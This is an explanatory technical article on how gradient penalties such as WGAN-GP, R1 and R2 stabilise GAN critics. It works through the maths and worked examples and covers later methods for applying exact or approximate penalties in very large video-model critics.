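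## How did the same penalty come to stabilise GAN critics?

From 2017, gradient penalties were also used to train networks that generate images. Such a network learns from a second network, the critic. Training often fails because the critic's score is too steep, too flat or still sloping when it should be level. Penalising the gradient of the score with respect to the critic's input reduces these problems. The most common version, R1, penalises the squared norm of the gradient, as Drucker and Le Cun did, but uses the gradient of the critic's score instead of a loss.

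### The critic's slope moves the generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, has two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The critic D, also called the discriminator, gives any sample x a score D(x). Training alternates between adjusting the critic to score real samples higher than generated ones and adjusting the generator to raise the scores of its samples.

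In the original GAN, the critic is a two-class classifier. Its score is a logit, which a sigmoid turns into the probability that the sample is real. Ideally, training ends when generated samples have the same distribution as real ones, and the critic can then do no better than give every sample a probability of ½.

Training never compares the generator's output with a real image directly. If θ stands for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives their gradient as

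(∂G/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓD(G(z))

times a factor that depends on the loss. The last part is the critic's input gradient at the generated sample. If it is positive for some pixel, training makes the generator brighten that pixel. An attacker uses the same kind of derivative to fool a classifier, but in a GAN this is how the generator learns.

The generator can therefore learn well only if the critic's slopes are neither too shallow nor too steep. A critic that separates real from generated samples perfectly may be almost flat around the generated ones, which gives the generator no direction to move in. A very steep critic makes the generator overshoot.

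### WGAN-GP: a target slope of one

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), from early 2017, limits the slope by requiring the critic to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its score never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Under this condition, the largest possible gap between the average scores of real and generated samples equals the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if all real data lie at 0 and all generated samples at 3, a critic with slope −1 gives a gap of 3, the distance between them. Without the limit, training could widen the gap indefinitely by making the critic steeper.

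WGAN enforced the condition by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges they tried. Weight decay had similar problems, which again shows that keeping weights small is a poor way to control gradients.

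Their alternative, WGAN-GP, penalises the slope itself. A critic update works as follows:

1. Draw a real sample x, a generated sample x̃ and a random number ε between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the two samples to get a point on the straight line between them, x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃.
3. Compute the critic's input gradient at x̂.
4. Update the critic's weights to reduce D(x̃) − D(x) + λ(‖∇ₓD(x̂)‖ − 1)².

The generator gets one update after every five critic updates. Gulrajani and colleagues used λ = 10 in all their experiments.

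A differentiable critic is 1-Lipschitz if its gradient norm is at most 1 everywhere, but no program can check every possible image. Gulrajani and colleagues applied the penalty at points on lines between real and generated images because they had proved that the ideal critic has a gradient norm of exactly 1 along these lines when the pairs are matched. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that WGAN-GP does not necessarily estimate the earth mover's distance, partly because it pairs the images at random.

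The penalty is a soft limit on the critic's slope. Suppose the real data is at 0, the generated samples are at 3, and the critic is D(x) = −sx. The loss is then −3s + 10(s − 1)², which is smallest at s = 1.15. If the generated samples move to 0.1, the best slope is 1.005. The generator therefore gets almost the same push at any distance from the data, which helps when its samples are far away but causes trouble once they are close.

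The penalty applies to each sample separately, so the critic cannot use batch normalisation, which makes each sample's score depend on the rest of the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalisation instead.

### How well WGAN-GP worked

To test stability, Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 random architectures, with different depths, widths, activation functions and normalisation, and trained each on small ImageNet pictures with both WGAN-GP and the classic GAN loss. They measured quality by the Inception score, which is high when a pretrained classifier labels the generated images confidently and finds many different classes among them. A standard GAN of the time scored 7.24. The table shows how many architectures scored above each threshold.

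| Score to pass | Only WGAN-GP passed | Both passed | Only the classic GAN passed | Neither passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 147 | 42 | 0 | 11 |
| 7 | 104 | 5 | 1 | 90 |

The difference is large, but WGAN-GP changes the loss as well as adding the penalty. A comparison with clipping on CIFAR-10 isolates the penalty better, since both methods used the Wasserstein loss. With the same optimiser and learning rate, the penalty led to faster learning and a better final score than clipping.

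On CIFAR-10 without labels, the best WGAN-GP model scored 7.86, slightly above the previous record of 7.72. The main benefit was that researchers could try architectures that had been too unstable to train, including networks with 101 layers. WGAN-GP took more computing time to learn than a standard GAN.

They also trained a generator of 32-character strings. Real text has exactly one letter in each position, while the generator outputs a mixture of letters, so an ordinary classifier can easily reject its output without giving the generator a useful gradient. A critic with a controlled slope still provides a gradient from the mixtures towards real letters. The generated strings contained many spelling errors but resembled English.

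The penalty did not prevent overfitting, which had been Drucker and Le Cun's concern. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, the critic's training and validation losses diverged with both clipping and the penalty.

It is also unclear whether slopes below 1 should be penalised, since the Lipschitz condition allows them. In trials with random architectures, the two-sided penalty scored higher 100 times and a one-sided version 77 times, a difference that could be due to chance. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends the one-sided penalty and reports that it makes training more stable and less sensitive to λ.

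### What changed since 1992

Gulrajani and colleagues cite neither double backpropagation nor tangent propagation. Their penalty needs the same second backpropagation as Drucker and Le Cun's, but the two penalties differ in three ways.

In a GAN, the penalty acts on the critic's score instead of a loss, so it does not fade as the error shrinks. The score is a single number, so its gradient with respect to the input is the critic's entire Jacobian. Penalising a whole Jacobian takes a lot of computation for a classifier with 1,000 outputs, but only one extra backward pass for a critic.

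WGAN-GP uses a target slope of one instead of zero. Tangent propagation already allowed nonzero targets, but they applied to the derivative along a chosen direction. WGAN-GP's target applies to the length of the gradient, which can point in any direction.

WGAN-GP applies the penalty at points between real and generated samples, whereas double backpropagation applies it only at training examples. These intermediate points cover some of the space that generated samples have to move through to reach the real data.

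### From noise back to double backpropagation

A month after WGAN-GP, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, arrived at a penalty with a target slope of zero. They started from the known remedy of adding random noise to both real and generated images before the critic scores them. Images occupy a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, so the real and generated sets may hardly overlap, which lets a critic separate them perfectly. Noise spreads both sets out until they overlap.

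In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, noise makes the training signal erratic unless the program draws a great many samples. Roth and colleagues therefore calculated the average effect of small noise, much as Bishop had done for ordinary networks. The curvature terms cancel when the critic is optimal, which leaves a penalty on squared slopes. For the classic GAN, this penalty is γ/2 times the sum of two averages:

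- (1 − p)² ‖∇ₓD‖², averaged over real samples;
- p² ‖∇ₓD‖², averaged over generated samples.

Here γ is the noise variance, D is the logit, and p is the critic's estimate of the probability that the sample is real.

This is exactly double backpropagation with λ = γ/2. The classic critic is a classifier trained on cross-entropy, and the input gradient of its loss has size (1 − p)‖∇ₓD‖ at a real sample and p‖∇ₓD‖ at a generated one. Squaring these gives the two terms above. So applying the 1992 penalty to a classifier that separates real from generated images has the same effect as adding a little noise when the classifier is close to optimal.

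Bishop's result for a two-class classifier had the factor p(1 − p) instead, but the two factors agree on average if the classifier's probabilities are right. For example, if 80% of the samples at some point are real and p = 0.8, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals p(1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.2.

The penalty of Roth and colleagues also shrinks when the critic is confident. But unlike an ordinary classifier, a GAN critic should end up completely uncertain, with p = ½, when the generator is perfect. Both weights are then ¼, so the penalty is still active.

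### R1, R2 and the one-parameter example

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, dropped the weights from the penalty and defined two versions. R1 is γ/2 times the average of ‖∇ₓD‖² over real samples, and R2 is the same quantity over generated samples. They also cite neither double backpropagation nor tangent propagation.

They explained why these penalties help using a GAN with one parameter in each network. All real data lie at 0, the generator always outputs the point θ, and the critic is D(x) = ψx, so ψ is its slope. The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generated point matches the data and the critic is flat.

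Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The critic has to score the generated point lower than the real one, so its slope becomes negative. Scores now increase to the left, so the generator moves towards 0. The slope is steepest when it reaches 0, so the generator continues past the data. The critic then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats.

The classic loss uses the function f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose slope at zero is f′(0) = ½. Near the solution, the parameters therefore change at the rates

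dθ/dt = ½ψ and dψ/dt = −½θ

where t is training time. (Mescheder and colleagues give the critic's score the opposite sign, which does not affect the result.) We can write the rates as a matrix with rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0). Its eigenvalues tell us how the system moves: a negative real part means that distances from the solution shrink, and an imaginary part means rotation. The eigenvalues are ±½i, so there is rotation without any shrinking, and θ² + ψ² stays constant.

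Real training takes finite steps, and if both networks update at the same time, these steps move the parameters away from the solution. With a step size of 0.2, the first step from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 changes ψ to −0.1 and leaves θ at 1. The sum θ² + ψ² grows from 1 to 1.01, and it keeps growing at every step. If the networks take turns updating, the parameters circle the solution without approaching it.

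The critic's slope is ψ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both equal ½γψ². The penalty changes the critic's rate to

dψ/dt = −½θ − γψ

and the eigenvalues become −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼). At γ = 1 the square root is zero and both eigenvalues equal −½, so the rotation disappears and the system converges. The table follows θ near the solution, as a fraction of its starting value, over the time that the unpenalised system takes to complete one circle.

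| Share of the circle | θ without a penalty | θ with R1, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter | 0 | 0.53 |
| One half | −1 | 0.18 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 0.05 |
| Full circle | 1 | 0.01 |

Training also converges with a weaker penalty, but slowly and with oscillations. At γ = 0.1, the eigenvalues have a real part of only −0.05. Too strong a penalty also slows training, because it makes the critic so flat that it hardly moves the generator. At γ = 4, the eigenvalues are about −3.94 and −0.06, and the one closer to zero determines how long training takes.

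Adding Gaussian noise also stabilises training here. Mescheder and colleagues' formula gives two eigenvalues of −½ when the noise has variance 2, the same as R1 gives at γ = 1. This fits the derivation by Roth and colleagues, who obtained the penalty as an approximation to adding noise.

Large GANs can have the same problem as this simple example. Real images vary along some directions in pixel space and hardly at all along others. Even when the generator matches the data perfectly, the classic loss does not force the critic to be flat in the directions that lead away from real images, and any slope there pushes the generator away from that match. Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 or R2 makes training converge for general GANs if it starts close enough to the solution, the learning rate is small and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. This means the solution is stable, but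 real training does not start near it, and the theorem does not show that training will reach it.

R1 also worked in experiments that went beyond the theorem. Without a penalty, the large image models soon collapsed to producing a few kinds of output. With R1, training stayed stable for a model of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for one that generated faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

### Why a target slope of one does not settle

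The critic should be flat at the solution, but WGAN-GP's penalty is zero only where the slope is 1 or −1. In the one-parameter example, the penalty ½γ(|ψ| − 1)² pushes ψ away from zero, most strongly when ψ is close to zero.

Suppose the generator is already perfect, so θ = 0, and the critic has a slope of ψ = 0.01. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, WGAN-GP raises the slope to 0.109 in one step, while R1 lowers it to 0.009. Under WGAN-GP, the generator then starts to move away from the data. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the changes in ψ do not shrink towards zero, so the system cannot converge to the solution.

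The proof assumes a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. The size of the jumps is proportional to the learning rate, and Gulrajani and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during their best CIFAR-10 runs. This may be one reason WGAN-GP works well in practice despite the negative result, which Mescheder and colleagues left unexplained. In their tests on four simple two-dimensional datasets, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty.

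*Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* reports that both targets had also improved GANs that do not use the Wasserstein loss, but that no theory yet explained why in 2019. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) introduces a new penalty with a target of zero, based on the same argument that a flat critic stops the generator from oscillating.

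### When R1 alone fails

R1 became the usual choice, notably in the StyleGAN series of face generators. But Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, found that R1 was not enough on a simple task, StackedMNIST. Each image in StackedMNIST combines three handwritten digits, so there are 1,000 possible combinations, or modes. A classifier can count how many a generator produces.

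They tried two losses with a small convolutional network. The classic loss scores real and generated images separately. The relativistic loss depends on the difference between the scores of a generated image and a real one.

| Loss | With R1 only | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Diverged | 693 modes |
| Relativistic | Diverged | 1,000 modes |

With R1 alone, the critic's gradient at generated images exploded. For the relativistic loss, no value of γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. Early in training the generated images are far from the real ones, so a powerful critic can be flat at every real image and extremely steep at the generated ones, where its gradient trains the generator. A ReLU classifier can likewise be flat at its training images and steep near them. R2 limits the critic's steepness at generated images by applying the penalty there.

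A GAN that trains stably can still produce images with little variety. Under the classic loss, a generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across a single boundary between real and generated, even if they cover only some of the modes. The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one, so the critic needs a boundary near every real image. But Huang and colleagues proved that this loss does not always converge without a penalty, and that adding R1 or R2 makes it converge near the solution.

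Training with R1 alone can be stable, although it failed on StackedMNIST. Huang and colleagues removed most of the special features from StyleGAN2 and trained it on faces with R1 alone, and it remained stable. They then built a new model, R3GAN, in stages and measured its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Better generators have a lower FID.

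| Model on 256 by 256 pixel faces | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| The same, with the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With a fully modernised network | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered the score from 12.46 by only 0.81, and the modern architecture lowered it by another 4.60. So R1 and R2 contributed mostly indirectly, by keeping training stable enough for a simpler and more modern network. After longer training and tuning, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

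### Smooth activations in critics

Smooth activation functions made strong penalties workable in classifiers, but they worsened image quality in R3GAN. Huang and colleagues report that GELU and two other smooth functions raised the FID, though they don't say by how much. They therefore kept leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs. They used it in both the generator and the critic, so the result may have more to do with how the generator produces images than with the penalty.

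The penalty also has to achieve different things in the two tasks. A robust classifier has to resist the worst change within a given distance of each image, so one steep spot nearby is enough to make it fail. A critic has to give the generator a useful direction on average, and the generated images shift throughout training, so R2 keeps acting at new points. These differences may make the corners of ReLU less harmful in a critic, but neither paper tests this explanation experimentally.

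Gulrajani and colleagues had no trouble training WGAN-GP critics with ReLU or leaky ReLU, even though the penalty's gradient is undefined at the corners. They failed with ELU, which has a continuous slope but a discontinuous second derivative. Replacing ELU with a smooth function of almost the same shape solved the problem. So smoothness can matter for a critic, but a function without corners is not necessarily better than ReLU.

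### Cheaper ways to control the critic

The second backpropagation makes each critic update much slower. StyleGAN2 saved time by computing the penalty in only some updates, which is called lazy regularisation. For example, if a penalised update takes 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one and only one update in ten includes the penalty, the average update takes 1.15 times as long. The penalty then needs ten times the weight to keep the same average strength.

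Spectral normalisation avoids the second derivative. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, no layer can then enlarge a change in its input, so the whole critic is 1-Lipschitz. *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) describes it as the most robust method of its time.

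The guarantee holds at every input, whereas a penalty acts only at sampled points, but it can be stricter than necessary. If one layer multiplies two features by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, both layers meet the limit exactly. Together they multiply each feature by 0.1, so the critic is ten times flatter than the condition requires. Spectral normalisation also sets only an upper limit on the slope. R1 makes the one-parameter example converge by pushing the critic to become flat once the generator matches the data, and spectral normalisation does not do this.

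### Approximating R1 in very large critics

For the largest models, the obstacle was software rather than speed. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, converted a diffusion model, which normally builds a video gradually over many steps, into a generator that needs only one. The generator and the critic were transformers with about 8 billion parameters each. Training collapsed easily at this size, so they needed R1, but several tools that make such training possible could not backpropagate through a backward pass:

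- FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing the full table of token pairs;
- fully sharded training in PyTorch (FSDP), which splits a model's weights across many GPUs;
- gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them later;
- other fused operators, which combine several operations into one fast routine.

Lin and colleagues replaced R1 with the squared difference between two scores:

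(D(x) − D(x + ξ))²

where x is a real sample and ξ is a small amount of Gaussian noise. For small noise the difference is about ξ·∇ₓD, so its average square is the noise variance times ‖∇ₓD‖². The program only has to run the critic on one more input and backpropagate in the ordinary way. The patent by Denker and colleagues avoided derivatives in tangent propagation in a similar way.

They gave this term a weight of 100 and used a noise variance of 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos. By the formula above, this corresponds to weights of about 1 and 10 on the squared gradient norm. A single random direction gives a very noisy estimate, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the true value. But the image model was trained on batches of 9,062 samples, and averaging over a batch reduces the error to about 1.5% if the samples' gradients are similar in size.

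Lin and colleagues report that the approximated penalty was critical for preventing collapse. The resulting model can generate two seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels in a single step. They could not compare the approximation with exact R1 at this scale, so how closely the two match there is unknown. With finite noise, the approximation also penalises curvature to some extent, as the finite-difference penalty for classifiers does.

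### An exact penalty with a frozen backbone

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) gives a way to compute R1 and R2 exactly without backpropagating through FlashAttention's backward pass. AgentGarten provides virtual worlds in which AI agents can practise. A game engine or simulator keeps track of each world, and a video model draws what the agent sees. A GAN critic helps to train the video model.

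The critic has two parts. A large pretrained network, the backbone B, turns the video x into features z = B(x), and a small head h turns the features into a score. Training changes only the head's weights φ. The backbone stays frozen, so its features and its Jacobian A do not depend on φ. The method has four steps:

1. Send a derivative backward through the head and the backbone to get the critic's input gradient, g = Aᵀu, where u is the gradient of the score with respect to the features. The penalty is ‖g‖².
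2. Send g forward through the backbone as a rate of change, which gives v = Ag.
3. Compute the directional derivative of the head along v, treating v as a constant.
4. Backpropagate from twice this directional derivative to the head's weights.

Step 2 is a forward pass like the one in tangent propagation, and *AgentGarten* cites Pearlmutter's algorithm for the products this pass computes. No step differentiates the backbone's backward pass. The head still needs second derivatives, but it is small enough to use ordinary operations whose second derivatives the software supports.

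A small example shows that the result is exact. Let the backbone be z = 2x and the head be φz, with φ = 3. Then u = 3, g = 2 × 3 = 6 and the penalty is 6² = 36. Step 2 gives v = 2 × 6 = 12. The head's directional derivative along v is 12φ. Doubling this gives 24φ, whose derivative with respect to φ is 24. The full critic is 2φx, so the penalty is 4φ². Differentiating this directly gives 8φ, which is also 24 at φ = 3.

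If training also changed the backbone's weight, a, the penalty would be a²φ², and its derivative with respect to a would be 36. The method does not compute this derivative, so Lin and colleagues, who found that training all the critic's parameters improved quality, could not use it.

Chi and colleagues used R1 and R2 with R3GAN's relativistic loss. In 30-second example videos, their renderer kept natural textures, while one trained without the critic developed repetitive patterns. However, the two training methods differed in other ways, and no experiment tested the effect of removing or approximating the penalty alone. The results show that exact R1 and R2 are feasible with a very large critic, but they don't show that the exact penalties work better than the noise approximation.

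### Can current attention software backpropagate twice?

*AgentGarten* and *FlashBoB*, which both appeared in September 2026, report that FlashAttention itself still could not run a second backward pass. FlashAttention is fast because it divides the attention table into small tiles that fit in the GPU's fastest memory. A second backward pass is difficult to divide this way because some of its results are sums along the rows of the table and others are sums down the columns.

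*FlashBoB* computes the two kinds of sum in separate passes. The first pass goes through the rows and saves two numbers for each, and the second uses these numbers as it goes through the columns. This avoids storing the full table, which would have had 69 billion entries per attention head at the longest sequence tested, 262,144 tokens.

The tests ran a single attention layer on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Ordinary PyTorch code ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, and the faster routines from *GradMem* ran out at 16,384. *FlashBoB* was also up to 9.4 times as fast as FlashBack, an earlier routine that avoids storing the table. In FlashBack, many parallel threads add to the same memory locations and must wait for one another.

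These routines compute the derivative that exact R1 needs in an attention layer, but *FlashBoB* proposes them for optimisers that use second derivatives and for models that learn during use, and does not test them on a GAN. They also solve only one of the problems that Lin and colleagues listed. An exact penalty on a fully trainable critic with billions of parameters would also have to work with sharded weights, gradient checkpointing and every other fused operator in the network.
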